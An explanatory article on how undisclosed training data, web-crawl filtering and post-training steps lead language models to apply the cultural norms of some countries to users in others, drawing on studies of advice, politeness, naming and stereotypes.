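# Undisclosed training data and the cultural norms AI systems carry from one country to another

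## What training data, cultural norms and disclosure mean here

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which word, or part of a word, is likely to come next. It learns to do this from a very large collection of writing. Companies in a few countries, chiefly the United States and China, build most of the widely used models, and people in nearly every country use them, often for advice. That advice can rest on assumptions about family, manners, law, religion or politics that are ordinary in one place and strange in another. Most developers do not say in detail what their models learned from, so users can rarely find out where these assumptions came from.

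*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) put ten dilemmas to three models from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, on behalf of imagined users in ten countries. In one everyday case, the user's family has found them someone to marry who is educated, financially stable and from a respected family. The user feels no emotional connection, but relatives say that feelings grow after commitment and have already begun making plans. The message ends, "I am from India. What should I do?" On marriage and women's careers, all three models leaned towards "follow your heart" advice.

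That answer treats marriage as a decision for the couple. Many users in India would welcome it, but a user who believes relatives have a rightful say may get little help in dealing with them. The study is more useful as an illustration than as a measurement, because it has only ten prompts and other language models scored the answers. Its survey benchmark also puts countries at the extreme end of a scale, which an average could reach only if every respondent had chosen that extreme.

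### How a model comes to exist, and who knows what

The developer, the organisation that trains the model, begins by assembling a training corpus, which is all the text or other material the model will learn from. It includes web pages, books, computer code, collections licensed from others and text generated by other models. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the supply chain behind this material, which includes collectors, licensors, labelling firms and paid workers. A data supplier knows how it collected its own part and on what terms, and the developer knows what it bought and downloaded. But often nobody holds a full record of provenance, meaning where a piece of data came from, who made it and how it reached the corpus. *The Data We Don't See* (Noh, 2026) cites an audit of more than 1,800 training datasets in which over 70 per cent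 lacked essential attribution information.

Next comes pretraining, the first and largest training stage. The model predicts text from the corpus, and the training process adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, to improve the predictions. If most of the advice columns in the corpus tell readers to put their own wishes first, the model becomes more likely to produce similar advice, even though no one writes that norm into it at this stage. The developer's engineers know which filters they ran over the corpus and how heavily they weighted each part of it. Pretraining produces a base model, which others can adapt into their own product or model.

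Post-training covers the later stages that shape how the model answers. Developers fine-tune the model on example answers, then train it on preferences or rewards so that it more often gives the kinds of answer that raters or scoring programs mark highly. Someone therefore has to decide which of two replies to the marriage question is better. The developer knows what instructions it gave the raters, the labelling firm knows whom it hired, and the raters know how they interpreted the instructions. Some developers also use distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. A company that distils a foreign model can pass that model's habits of advice on to its own model while knowing no more than the public does about the foreign model's training corpus.

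In the last stage, deployment, an organisation such as a bank, clinic or school uses the model in a product or service, possibly in another country. *Culturally-Grounded Governance for Multilingual Language Models* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) lists the poor fit between global deployment and local norms among the main governance problems of such models. The deployer knows its users and the standing instructions it has added, but it knows only what the developer has chosen to tell it about the corpus. The user sees the model's answers. Neither can confidently infer the training data from those answers. Shen and colleagues point out that a model can memorise a document without ever reproducing it, and that questioning the model cannot show whether people consented to the use of their data or what the data workers earned.

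### What counts as a cultural norm

Researchers in this field use the word "culture" loosely. *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning* (Plum, Lutgen and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of more than 90 papers, none of which explicitly defined culture. A cultural norm is narrower and easier to test. It is a shared expectation in a group or place about what is proper, normal or owed to others.

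The Persian custom of taarof, a system of ritual politeness, is one example. A taxi driver in Iran may wave away the fare and say, "Be my guest this time." The passenger is expected to insist on paying. A passenger who says thank you and gets out is polite by many foreign standards but has broken the norm. In *We Politely Insist*, Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues (2025) assembled 450 such scenes and used a program to rate the politeness of replies from one model, the now old Llama 3. It rated about 84 per cent of the replies as polite or somewhat polite, but only about 42 per cent met Iranian expectations where the scene called for taarof. Native Persian speakers met those expectations 82 per cent of the time, so not everyone follows even a well-established norm in every case.

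Cultural knowledge is what a model can correctly say about a place's customs when asked, as distinct from the norms it applies unasked. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, tested the two separately. They used conversations that held small clues to the user's country, such as the name of a French shop or the format of a phone number, followed by a question about a picture, such as what temperature it showed. When asked directly, the models named the right country about 80 per cent of the time after one clue and almost always after two. Their choice of measurement units improved much more slowly. Telling the larger models to work out the user's background before answering closed most of the gap. The experiment shows the failure in a simple case, because units have a right answer in each country. It leaves open how large the failure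 is for family advice, since duties to one's parents have no such answer.

A model's default norm is the norm it applies when a prompt doesn't specify a place or group. A mismatch is a gap between the norms a model applies and those of the people among whom it is deployed.

Language is a poor guide to which norm would fit, because many places share a language. Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) report in *Location Not Found* that a model asked in Spanish for the national emergency number answered "911", which is right in Mexico but wrong in Spain, where the number is 112. They also note that French is an official language in 29 countries. The language of a prompt does carry some information. In the taarof scenes, switching from English to Persian raised the score of the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 from 37 to 69 per cent, perhaps because Persian, unlike Spanish, points mainly to one country.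 *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) compared two model families, Google's Gemma and OpenAI's, and found that better command of a language went with a closer fit to local survey answers in Portuguese, for instance, but not consistently in other languages.

 

Cultural norms also vary within a country. In *Common to Whom?*, Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026) asked people in five regions of India several hundred questions about daily life. Every region had a settled answer to 132 of the questions, but all five gave the same answer to only 52 of those, or 39 per cent. For example, shops in the north discount most often at Diwali, and shops in the east at Durga Puja. The true share of common practice may well be higher, because the study counted "silk" and "silk and cotton" as different answers and had only five respondents in each region.

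Assuming that a model has the norms of its developer's country can be misleading. *CCD-Bench* (2025) gave models decisions with several legitimate options and found that they tended to favour Nordic and Germanic styles of advice. Miao and colleagues found that models mixed conventions from different countries. Without clues to the user's country, models that named one most often named the United States, and they mostly gave prices in dollars but measurements in metric units.

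A political opinion is a position on a question that people within a society dispute. Two Iranians who disagree about their government may still share the cultural norm of insisting on paying the driver. The distinction between opinion and norm is less clear when the norm concerns politics, such as whether people may criticise a ruler in public.

### What outsiders cannot see

Training-data opacity means that outsiders cannot learn what material a developer used, in what proportions, or how the developer selected it. Each gap keeps them from answering a different question about a mismatch such as the marriage advice.

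If a developer does not disclose its sources, nobody outside it can say whether the training data included any text in which families help choose a spouse. The developer may never have collected Indian advice columns or Hindi family forums, or it may have collected millions of pages of them and the cause is something else.

A list of sources does not show how much each one contributed. A corpus could include text from every country and still take most of its writing about marriage from one. Without the proportions, outsiders cannot test whether a norm prevails in a model's answers because it prevailed in its training data.

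Selection decisions include which pages a filter discards as low-quality, which parts of the corpus the developer repeats, and which answers raters learn to score higher. When these decisions are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether the developer inherited a bias from the web or introduced it, so they cannot say whose decision would have to change.

Developers can disclose some things about their training data and not others. Shen and colleagues distinguish descriptions of data, which are mostly what disclosure laws require, from access to the data itself. Access can mean being able to check whether a given document is in the corpus, seeing a set of samples, or seeing the whole corpus. With an open-data model, outsiders can inspect the corpus as well as the weights. This makes it easier to check data attribution methods, which estimate which training documents contributed to a given output.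 Even an open corpus does not by itself show what data the developer discarded.

### From sources to users

The concern about imported norms is a causal claim with several steps. The sources available to a developer must represent some places more than others, and the corpus the developer builds from them must preserve or increase that imbalance. The model must then learn the norms of those places and apply them by default to users elsewhere. Finally, its answers must affect what those users do or believe, or how well a service works for them. Evidence for one step is not evidence for the next, because a developer can correct for unbalanced sources, post-training can override what the model learned in pretraining, and a user can name a country or ignore the advice.

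Research on image recognition offers a precedent. *No Classification without Representation* (Shankar, Halpern and colleagues, 2017) found that, among images in two public datasets whose location could be identified, 32 to 45 per cent came from the United States and only 1 or 2 per cent each from China and India. It also found that one classifier tended to label Indian bridegrooms as chain mail. *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) tested six systems on household photographs from 54 countries. Accuracy was about 10 per cent lower for the poorest homes than for the richest, and about 15 percentage points lower in Somalia and Burkina Faso than in the United States.

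A mismatch can also arise even when the data isn't skewed. Any single emergency number a model gives to users who haven't named a place will be wrong for some of them. A corpus that represented every Spanish speaker in exact proportion would hold far more text from Mexico than from Honduras, and a model that always gave the most common answer would often be wrong for Hondurans. The models that Miao and colleagues tested could identify the user's country and still answer in the wrong units.

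Post-training can also add a mismatch. Mor-Lan and colleagues compared base models with versions further trained to follow instructions. The instruction-trained versions more often gave American answers to questions in other languages. They also listed more answers per question, and the added answers often included the American one. A complete list of the pretraining data would not by itself explain that increase.

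## How a web corpus comes to favour some countries

Many pretraining corpora begin with Common Crawl, an American nonprofit that has copied web pages since 2008 and gives the copies away. A Mozilla Foundation study cited by Common Crawl found that at least 64 per cent of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 were trained on filtered versions of this archive. The study does not cover today's leading models, but because the archive is public, outsiders can follow much of how its pages are processed for a corpus. Developers sort the pages by language, discard those they judge poor, remove duplicates and unwanted material, and decide how much of each source to use in training. Any of these steps can change how much each country is represented, even if nobody intends it.

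### Which pages the crawler collects

A crawler is a program that visits known web addresses, copies the pages and notes their links as candidates for later visits. It cannot copy the whole web, so it has to prioritise. Common Crawl's crawler relies largely on harmonic centrality, a measure of how close a site is to the rest of the web. Every other site adds to a site's score the inverse of the fewest links needed to get from one to the other, so a site that links directly adds 1, a site two links away adds 1/2, and so on. A site with direct links from 1,000 others therefore scores at least 1,000, while a site whose only incoming link comes from a site nobody links to scores 1.

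A regional newspaper can have many readers but few incoming links, especially where few other sites exist to link to it. Stefan Baack concluded in a 2024 study for the Mozilla Foundation that Common Crawl is not a representative sample of the web, and that prioritising sites by their incoming links makes those of digitally marginalised communities less likely to be included. However, the crawler limits its requests to any single site, so the highest-ranked sites tend to have fewer pages in the archive than their rank would suggest.

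The crawler also returns to pages it already knows. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 2.14 billion pages, of which about 0.7 billion had addresses new to the archive. A region that earlier crawls missed therefore catches up slowly. Common Crawl (2024) acknowledged that its data had always leaned towards English and asked speakers of other languages to submit addresses where the crawler could start. The list later reached 5,535 addresses in 193 languages, about 29 per language. Each address can lead to many pages, but the list is a small correction to an archive of this size.

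Common Crawl also publishes the share of pages by the ending of the web address. In its 2026 crawls, the endings of European countries account for 29.7 per cent of pages, Asian ones for 8.9 per cent, South American ones for 3.0 per cent and African ones for 0.6 per cent. Germany's ending, .de, has about seven times as many pages as all the African endings together. In 2014, Africa's share was 0.18 per cent and Asia's was 0.83 per cent. These figures don't show which countries the 45 per cent of pages with .com or .net addresses come from, because those endings belong to no country. North American endings have only 1.6 per cent of pages, mainly because American sites often use .com.

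### Language shares

The next step labels each raw page by language. Common Crawl uses a program that recognises 160 languages, and its statistics count each page under its main language. Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi (2026) report in *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* that English had 40.6 per cent of pages in the July 2026 crawl, Turkish 1.3 per cent, Persian 0.7 per cent and Arabic slightly less than Persian. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) compares slightly different Common Crawl figures with each language's share of the world's speakers. The last column of the table gives the share of pages divided by the share of speakers.

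| Language | Share of pages (%) | Share of speakers (%) | Pages relative to speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 42.1 | 18.5 | 2.3 |
| Russian | 6.5 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| German | 5.7 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Japanese | 5.6 | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| Chinese | 5.6 | 14.3 | 0.4 |
| French | 4.4 | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| Spanish | 4.4 | 6.8 | 0.6 |
| Arabic | 0.7 | 4.1 | 0.2 |

These figures do not show whether the crawler causes the imbalance or copies it from the web. The survey firm W3Techs, which Mortazavi and colleagues cite, found English on 49.6 per cent of websites in July 2026. OBDILCI, an observatory of linguistic diversity on the internet, puts English at about 20 per cent of all web pages and Chinese at 19 per cent. If OBDILCI is right, the share of English in Common Crawl is twice that of the web, and the share of Chinese is less than a third that of the web. But some of OBDILCI's figures are estimates, and W3Techs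 counts sites instead of pages, so the two sets of figures are hard to compare.

A developer who wants an English corpus uses language identification to exclude pages. When Leon-Leee, in *about language distribution*, asked the makers of one dataset about its languages, they replied that for its web portion they had kept only pages that a program scored at 0.65 or higher for English. A page that mixes English with Hindi could easily score below such a threshold. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) studied 10.3 million web pages on which site owners describe themselves, and found that language identification can overlook English writing from some regions.

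The total loss may be modest. *Infini-News* (2026) ran two language identifiers over the same 1.36 billion news articles. One classified 507 million as English and the other 521 million, a difference of less than 3 per cent. However, edited news is easy to classify, and a small overall difference could still be large for a particular country.

### From a language to a country

A developer who knows only that a page is in English cannot tell whether it comes from Lagos or Chicago. In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) tried to add each page's region to FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two public corpora that the company Hugging Face built from Common Crawl. They used clues in each page's address, such as a country ending or a language-and-country code, and a table of sites whose region they had worked out from other records. They could assign a region to only 25.6 per cent of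 the 30.9 billion documents.

Even those labels are uncertain. Of the labels the researchers were most confident in, 41 per cent matched the region the page declared and 22 per cent matched the country of its server. This is partly because "region" can mean several things. The researchers give the example of an Egyptian recipe in Arabic that a French company's servers deliver from a .com address. The largest labelled group in their data is British English, with 1.33 billion documents, probably because so many American pages carry no country in their address.

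Places that share a language write about different things. Al Ghussin and colleagues compared the mix of topics between pairs of countries on a scale where 0 means an identical mix. Egypt and Morocco differed by 0.079 in Arabic, and India and the United States by 0.071 in English. Random halves of a single country's pages in one language rarely differed by more than 0.002. There is therefore good evidence that the countries differ, but not of how they differ. Two people who sorted the topics into cultural categories often disagreed, and the automatic sorting matched their agreed answers in only 22 per cent of cases.

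A country label also doesn't show which country a text describes. An Egyptian site can publish an article on French football or a machine translation of an American article. In *FineWeb-CLaR*, 34 per cent of language-region combinations drew more than half their documents from a single site. A few dozen drew all their documents from one site, typically a multilingual portal or a site full of machine-translated pages.

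Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models*, reduced this ambiguity by choosing mostly languages whose speakers live largely in one country. They asked two OpenAI models, both now old, to answer 94 World Values Survey questions as a citizen of a given country would, for 21 country-language pairs. They counted an answer as wrong if it was at least 50 per cent away from the real national average. The language's share of websites explained 72 per cent of the variation in accuracy between countries for GPT-4-turbo, but only 44 per cent for the newer GPT-4o.

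This fits the idea that more text gives a model better knowledge of a country's values, but does not establish it, because countries with many websites also differ in wealth and in how much foreigners write about them. The scoring rule adds some noise, since it counts an answer of 3 as wrong where the true average is 2, but an answer of 5 as right where the average is 8. The study also tested only cultural knowledge, not default norms.

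### What a quality filter removes

Developers next try to separate useful writing from spam, menus and gibberish. Some filters are simple rules, such as a minimum number of words. *DCAD-2000* (2025) notes that fixed thresholds work inconsistently across languages because features such as average word count differ. A threshold that suits English can discard good pages in another language. FineWeb-2's developers tuned their thresholds separately for more than 1,000 languages, which takes a lot of computing.

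Other filters are classifiers, programs that learn to recognise good text from examples. The choice of examples therefore determines what counts as good writing. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the kind of classifier OpenAI used for GPT-3, which learned from sources such as Wikipedia and books, and ran it on American high school newspapers. It gave higher scores to newspapers from larger schools and from wealthier, better educated and more urban areas. The scores did not match other measures of quality, such as factual reliability or literary acclaim.

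That study concerns differences within one country and did not measure what such a filter does to Indian or Kenyan pages. *AboutMe* came closer to measuring this. Lucy and colleagues ran ten quality and language filters over their self-descriptions and found that some quality classifiers in effect filtered by topic. This may affect which norms remain in a corpus as much as geography does. A classifier that gives encyclopaedic prose high scores could keep an article about marriage law and discard a forum where people discuss what they owe their parents.

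A filter that keeps a larger share of one region's pages than another's increases the first region's share of the corpus. Suppose region A supplies 60 of every 100 pages and region B supplies 40. If the filter keeps 30 per cent of A's pages and 10 per cent of B's, 18 pages from A and 4 from B remain, so A's share rises from 60 per cent to about 82 per cent.

Only the ratio between the two rates affects this result, however strict the filter is. If the filter had kept 10 per cent of both regions' pages, A would still have 60 per cent of the corpus. In the example, A starts with 1.5 pages for every page from B, and its pages are three times as likely to survive, so it ends with 4.5. Ratios from successive steps multiply, so the combined effect can be large even when neither step alone looks drastic. If a later step keeps A's pages at twice the rate of B's, A will have 9 pages for every page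 from B, or 90 per cent of the corpus.

Developers can also apply different filters to different languages. The developers of Apertus, an open model from Swiss universities, used FineWeb-2 for languages other than English. According to *Apertus* (2025), they kept only the top 10 or 33 per cent of documents by quality score for 20 large languages, including Arabic, Persian and Indonesian, and took a random sample for all the others. A random sample preserves the balance between regions, apart from chance variation, but the balance between Egyptian and Gulf writing in Arabic depended on which documents scored highest.

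### Duplicates, blocklists and weights

The web contains many copies of the same text, and developers usually keep only one. Which country loses most depends on whose pages repeat. If forty national news sites carry the same agency report, the corpus may keep only one site's copy. But a program that matches words will not detect that an Arabic page is a translation of an English one, so the same article can enter the corpus once in each language.

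Developers also remove pages they consider offensive. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) studied C4, an English corpus that Google had made from a single Common Crawl snapshot. Google had dropped every page that contained any word on a list of obscene and other unwanted terms. The researchers estimated that this removed 42 per cent of documents in African American English and 32 per cent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only about 6 per cent of those in White American English. The filter was also more likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual minorities.

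About half the pages sampled from C4 came from servers in the United States. India, with tens of millions of English speakers, had 3.4 per cent as many pages as the United States. Server location is only a rough guide to where a page comes from, because an Indian site can rent space on an American server. Newer work such as *FineWeb-CLaR* covers far more text and many more languages, but it labels only pages that had already passed filtering.

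The last decision is how often to use each source in training. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), OpenAI reported that filtered Common Crawl text made up more than 80 per cent of the material available for GPT-3 but only 60 per cent of the text used in training. The model was trained on Wikipedia more than three times over, but on less than half of the Common Crawl text. A small source can therefore have more influence than its page count suggests. State media, for instance, supply only 0.2 to 0.4 per cent of pages in the English FineWeb crawls that *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) lists.

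Weighting can partly correct the imbalance that filtering creates. In the made-up example, a developer could restore the original balance of 60 to 40 by training the model on each of region B's 4 pages three times. But those would still be only 4 different pages, and the content of the other 36 would be missing.

Cutting English text is a less reliable fix. In an early version of their analysis, Al Ghussin and colleagues used a sample with only about a fiftieth of FineWeb's English text, and the Caribbean seemed to have almost no pages on any cultural topic. When they included all the English text, every topic had at least 50 documents for the Caribbean. Much of the Caribbean writes in English, so a developer who cuts English text to make room for other cultures also cuts text from countries such as Jamaica.

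### Arabic text with Western content

Developers could solve under-representation by adding text in the languages they lack if the problem were only one of language. *Having Beer after Prayer?* (Naous, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known test of this idea. Its benchmark, CAMeL, contrasts Arab and Western culture through 20,368 names of people, dishes, drinks, clothes, cities, authors, places of worship and sports clubs, all written in Arabic. It also has 628 prompts made from real posts on X, each with one word or name removed. In 250 of them, the context calls for something Arab, such as the name of today's dish in a post boasting about the writer's Arab cooking. The other 378 give no cultural hint.

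The researchers took many pairs of candidates for the gap, one Arab and one Western, and checked which candidate in each pair the model assigned a higher probability. A model's score is the percentage of pairs in which that was the Western candidate. In the Arab contexts, an ideal model would score close to 0.

The researchers tested 16 models. In the Arab contexts, average scores ran from about 40 to 65 per cent. Models trained only on Arabic also scored high, though most multilingual models scored higher. A model that chose at random would score 50, so for many of the models "indifference" is a better word than the researchers' "preference" for Western culture. More tellingly, scores were about the same whether or not the prompt called for something Arab. Adding a special marker for Arab culture hardly helped, but putting a few Arab examples before the prompt lowered the score for most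 models.

In another test, models wrote stories in Arabic, and "poor" appeared more often with Arab characters and "wealthy" with Western ones. Most models were also worse at recognising Arab place names in a sentence than Western ones, by up to 20 points on a 100-point scale. Nearly all misread positive sentences as negative more often when the sentences contained an Arab name or item.

To test whether the training text could be responsible, Naous and colleagues compared six Arabic corpora. They trained a simple model on each one that predicts a word from the three before it by counting how often the sequence occurs. Such a model has no post-training and no other languages, so its score reflects the corpus fairly directly. Arabic Wikipedia was the most Western of the six, followed by international news and then web pages from Common Crawl. Local news and posts from X were the least Western.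 A large part of Arabic Wikipedia deals with Western subjects, and the researchers suspect that machine translation explains some of the web result.

Developers often treat Wikipedia as high-quality text, use it as an example of good writing when training filters and, as with GPT-3, repeat it in training. If they do the same with Arabic Wikipedia, each of these choices could make the corpus more Western while its share of Arabic text stays the same or rises.

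The amount and source of text are only part of the explanation, because how well a model handles the same names can also depend on the language of the passage. Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, built a larger version of the benchmark in both Arabic and English. When Llama 3.3 was asked to pick out a place name from an Arabic passage, it succeeded 81 per cent of the time for Arab places and 96 per cent for Western ones. With the same passages in English, it scored about 99 and 100 per cent.

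One reason is that many Arabic names are also ordinary words. The name of the dish makloube, for example, also means "flipped". Accuracy was best for names that occurred between about 1,000 and 100,000 times in a sample of web text. It fell for names that occurred more than a million times, many of which had several meanings. More Arabic text of the same kind might therefore do little to improve accuracy on these names. *Which India Survives Translation?* (Rathore, 2026) reports that a later benchmark found a similar failure across nine Asian languages.

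On this evidence, adding text in the local language is not enough, because it also matters who wrote the text and what it is about. The ranking of the six corpora suggests that local news and everyday posts would help more than additional Wikipedia text, though Naous and colleagues did not train a full-sized model to check. Their tests also concern dishes and place names, and a model that correctly completes a sentence about lunch could still give a user in Cairo marriage advice suited to an American family.

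### What outsiders can inspect

For a closed model, outsiders can inspect only the crawl, and only if the developer used Common Crawl. Anyone can download the archives, but outsiders usually cannot learn which ones a developer chose or what it collected with its own crawler. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (2026) notes that Common Crawl's statistics describe the pages it published but do not model what it is sampling from.

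Outsiders can study language identification, quality filtering and the removal of duplicates or offensive pages by running public tools on public pages and counting what is removed, as Lucy and colleagues did. This shows what a known filter does, but it cannot show what a particular company's filter did, because the company may have used other examples, thresholds or word lists. Outsiders cannot see the final weights unless the developer publishes them.

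Researchers therefore use substitutes for the undisclosed data. Naous and Xu wanted to know how often each Arab name appeared in the models' training data, but had to use counts from mC4, a public corpus made from Common Crawl. If a developer had added a large collection of Arabic books, or filtered out most Arabic forums, the mC4 counts would not have reflected it.

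## How later training and borrowed models add or remove norms

A model that has only been pretrained may respond to the arranged-marriage question by continuing the text, for instance with a question from another worried reader. Post-training teaches it to answer, and each step of that training can add or remove norms.

### Example answers, raters and written rules

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects prompts and good answers, and the model learns to predict the answers as it earlier learned to predict web pages. The collection is tiny compared with the pretraining corpus, but every example shows the model how to address a user. If most sample answers about family quarrels recommend setting boundaries with relatives, the model will tend to give that advice, even if its corpus contained other advice.

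The developer then adjusts the model to the preferences of raters, who see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A common method uses their choices to give each answer a score, so that the gap between two scores reflects how often raters prefer one answer to the other. Further training makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for differing too much from the earlier model.

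Training on raters' preferences can turn a majority view into nearly the only view. Suppose 70 per cent of raters prefer an answer that tells the user to refuse the match, 30 per cent prefer one that suggests talking to a trusted aunt first, and the model initially gives each answer equally often. In the standard theory, training multiplies the odds of the popular answer by (0.7/0.3)^(1/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model. With β at 1, the model gives the popular answer 70 per cent of the time, matching the raters. With β at 0.1, a common choice, the odds become about 4,800 to 1. Real training stops well short of this limit but pushes in the same direction. A norm held by a minority of raters can therefore disappear from the answers even if the raters were a fair sample of the public.

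The rater can also be another AI model. *The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026) describes UltraFeedback, a popular public preference dataset, as user prompts with AI feedback. A developer who trains on it adopts the preferences of the models that gave the feedback, whose own training was undisclosed.

Many developers also write down how a model should behave, then have people or other models write and grade answers by those rules. Even a neutral-sounding rule that mentions no country can carry a norm. For example, a grader who applies "Respect the user's autonomy" to the marriage question will probably mark down an answer that treats the parents' wishes as binding. A deployer's standing instructions can carry norms in a similar way, without changing the model's weights. Some rules come from governments. The Washington Times (2025) reports that a 2023 Chinese directive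 requires AI companies to teach their models to stick to "core socialist values".

### How much of the later data is about culture

Sahu and colleagues at the research lab of the Canadian company Cohere measured how much cultural content different kinds of training data contain. They had one of Cohere's models label 5.6 million items from ten public datasets. An item counted as cultural if it involved, for example, a custom, a value, a stereotype, or a local food or holiday. The table gives the results for six of the datasets.

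| Dataset | Use | Items labelled | Cultural items (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Pretraining | 860,000 | 65.0 |
| Dolci Instruct | Example answers | 1,510,000 | 12.1 |
| UltraFeedback | Preferences | 61,900 | 17.9 |
| OpenThoughts | Reasoning | 110,000 | 0.8 |
| Aya | Example answers, from volunteers in many countries | 134,000 | 68.0 |
| PRISM | Preferences, from people in many countries | 8,010 | 50.3 |

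The first four rows are the "funnel" of the title. The researchers describe a consistent decline from one stage to the next, but the share is higher in UltraFeedback than in Dolci, which developers would use earlier. The rows are also separate public datasets, and no single model was necessarily trained on all of them, so they cannot show what happened inside a commercial developer's pipeline.

Two choices in the method make the drop after pretraining look steeper. The CulturaX sample has 100,000 English documents and about 10,000 in each other language, so it over-represents small languages compared with the full dataset. The researchers also labelled the whole text of each web page but only the prompts in the later datasets, and a long page has more room for a passing mention of a festival than a one-line question. They also left computer code and similar material out of their Dolci sample,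 which makes the drop look less steep.

Much of the drop comes from a change in subject matter. Mathematics makes up 42 per cent of the Dolci sample and 89 per cent of OpenThoughts, but less than 0.1 per cent of CulturaX. If Dolci kept its mix of subjects but each subject had the same cultural share as in CulturaX, about 35 per cent of its items would be cultural, down from 65 per cent in CulturaX. The rest of the fall, to 12 per cent, comes from lower cultural shares within subjects. In the social sciences, for instance, the share is 87 per cent in CulturaX and 39 per cent in Dolci. Some of this second fall may come from labelling only the prompts.

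The labels are not very reliable. Three people labelled a subset in each of seven languages or scripts, and the researchers scored their agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. For culture, agreement ranged from 0.24 in French to 0.57 in Korean. People agreed much more about which place an item concerned, with scores above 0.7 in every language except Korean. Such disagreement cannot explain a drop from 65 per cent to 1 per cent, but the difference between Dolci and UltraFeedback may mean little.

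Aya and PRISM show that later training data can be rich in cultural content when people from many countries write it. But translation only spreads the same content over more languages, which Sahu and colleagues note leaves its cultural diversity unchanged. If a developer translates an American exchange about asking a boss for a pay rise into Hausa, the model gets American advice in Hausa. Synthetic data, which models write, is similarly limited because it can contain little that the model did not learn elsewhere.

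The researchers then tried two remedies on Tiny Aya, a small multilingual model, after translating 50,000 English prompts from Dolci into 66 other languages. For the first, they kept only the 15 per cent of items with cultural content and trained a finished version of the model further on those. Its accuracy on NormAd, which tests whether a model can judge everyday behaviour by a given country's norms, rose by only 0.2 points, while its score on a mathematics test fell by 5. Earlier studies got better results with material that people had collected for its cultural content, which suggests that filtering a general dataset is a poor substitute.

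The second remedy kept all the data and added labels. The researchers attached tags for culture, place, subject, task and language to each item's prompt and answer, then removed many of the tags at random so that the model would learn to work without them. Compared with the same training without labels, accuracy rose from 65.4 to 73.4 per cent on NormAd and from 41.3 to 47.3 per cent on a test of social stereotypes. The score for knowledge of everyday life in different countries fell by 1 point. The model apparently got better at using what it knew without learning more about any culture. Because it received all the tags together, the cultural ones may not account for all of the improvement.

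### Pretraining or post-training?

A shortage of cultural content in later training data does not prove that later training makes a model biased. Two studies that traced bias through training disagree about when it appears. *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?* (Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados, 2026) found the first clear signs after supervised fine-tuning. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that bias arose very early in pretraining and changed little afterwards. A difference between models is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because both studies tested OLMo 2, an open-data model whose developer publishes versions from several stages of training.

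Fernandez de Landa and colleagues measured which countries a model mentions when it has to pick one. They prepared 1,320 questions about culture that didn't specify a place, such as what values shape family life, and told models to be brief and choose the place themselves. Eight widely used chat models answered in 24 languages, and another model recorded the countries in each answer. Between 43 and 78 per cent of answers, depending on the model, named a country where the language of the question is official. Among countries where it is not, Japan and the United States came up most often, ahead of India, China and France.

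To find out when this pattern appears, the researchers compared versions of the same models before and after post-training, in English only. They scored how evenly the mentions were spread, from 0 if one country got them all to 1 if every country got the same number. The score is normalised entropy, which is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ divided by its maximum possible value, where pᵢ is each country's share of the mentions. The smaller of two OLMo 2 models scored 0.84 after pretraining, 0.63 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.64 at the end of post-training. The larger one scored 0.77, 0.65 and 0.71. After fine-tuning, both named many more countries, but a larger share of their mentions went to a few, above all Japan and the United States. The Chinese model family Qwen2.5 shifted in the same direction.

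Part of this shift may come from the prompts. A base model cannot reliably follow an instruction such as "choose the place yourself", so the researchers gave all the versions a sentence to complete, which suits base models better than chat models. Their results also suggest that pretraining matters. The chat models named a wider variety of countries in languages that have more text in Common Crawl, with a rank correlation of 0.84.

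Yahia and colleagues measured stereotypes instead. They used pairs of English sentences that differ in a word or two, for example one describing Italy as full of lazy people and the other as full of diligent people. A model's bias score is the share of pairs in which it assigns the stereotype the higher probability, so 50 per cent means no overall lean. Across more than 780 saved versions of various models, the scores rose steeply at the start of pretraining and then levelled off. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, the steepest rise came within the first 7 per cent of pretraining, while the model was still learning the basics of the language.

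They also checked the scores against the training text. For each pair, they calculated how much more often the words of the stereotype occur together in the corpus than chance would predict, and compared this with the figure for the opposite sentence. Models tended to favour the stereotype where the corpus did. This link was absent before training, appeared within the first few thousand steps and lasted through post-training. Later stages changed the strength of some stereotypes. Those about professions grew by 14 per cent in one OLMo 2 model and shrank by 9 per cent in one Llama model. But internal signals copied from a base model into its post-trained version had almost the same effect on the stereotypes as the post-trained model's own signals, which suggests that post-training left the underlying mechanism in place.

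The two results are compatible because the studies tested different things. Yahia and colleagues measured the probabilities that models assigned to sentences the researchers had written, which reveals associations a model may never express in a chat. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues had the models write, so their results show which associations the models express most readily. A model can keep all of the thousands of associations about family life it learned in pretraining, while fine-tuning changes which of them appear in its answers. This explanation is consistent with the finding of Mor-Lan and colleagues that instruction-trained versions gave American answers more often.

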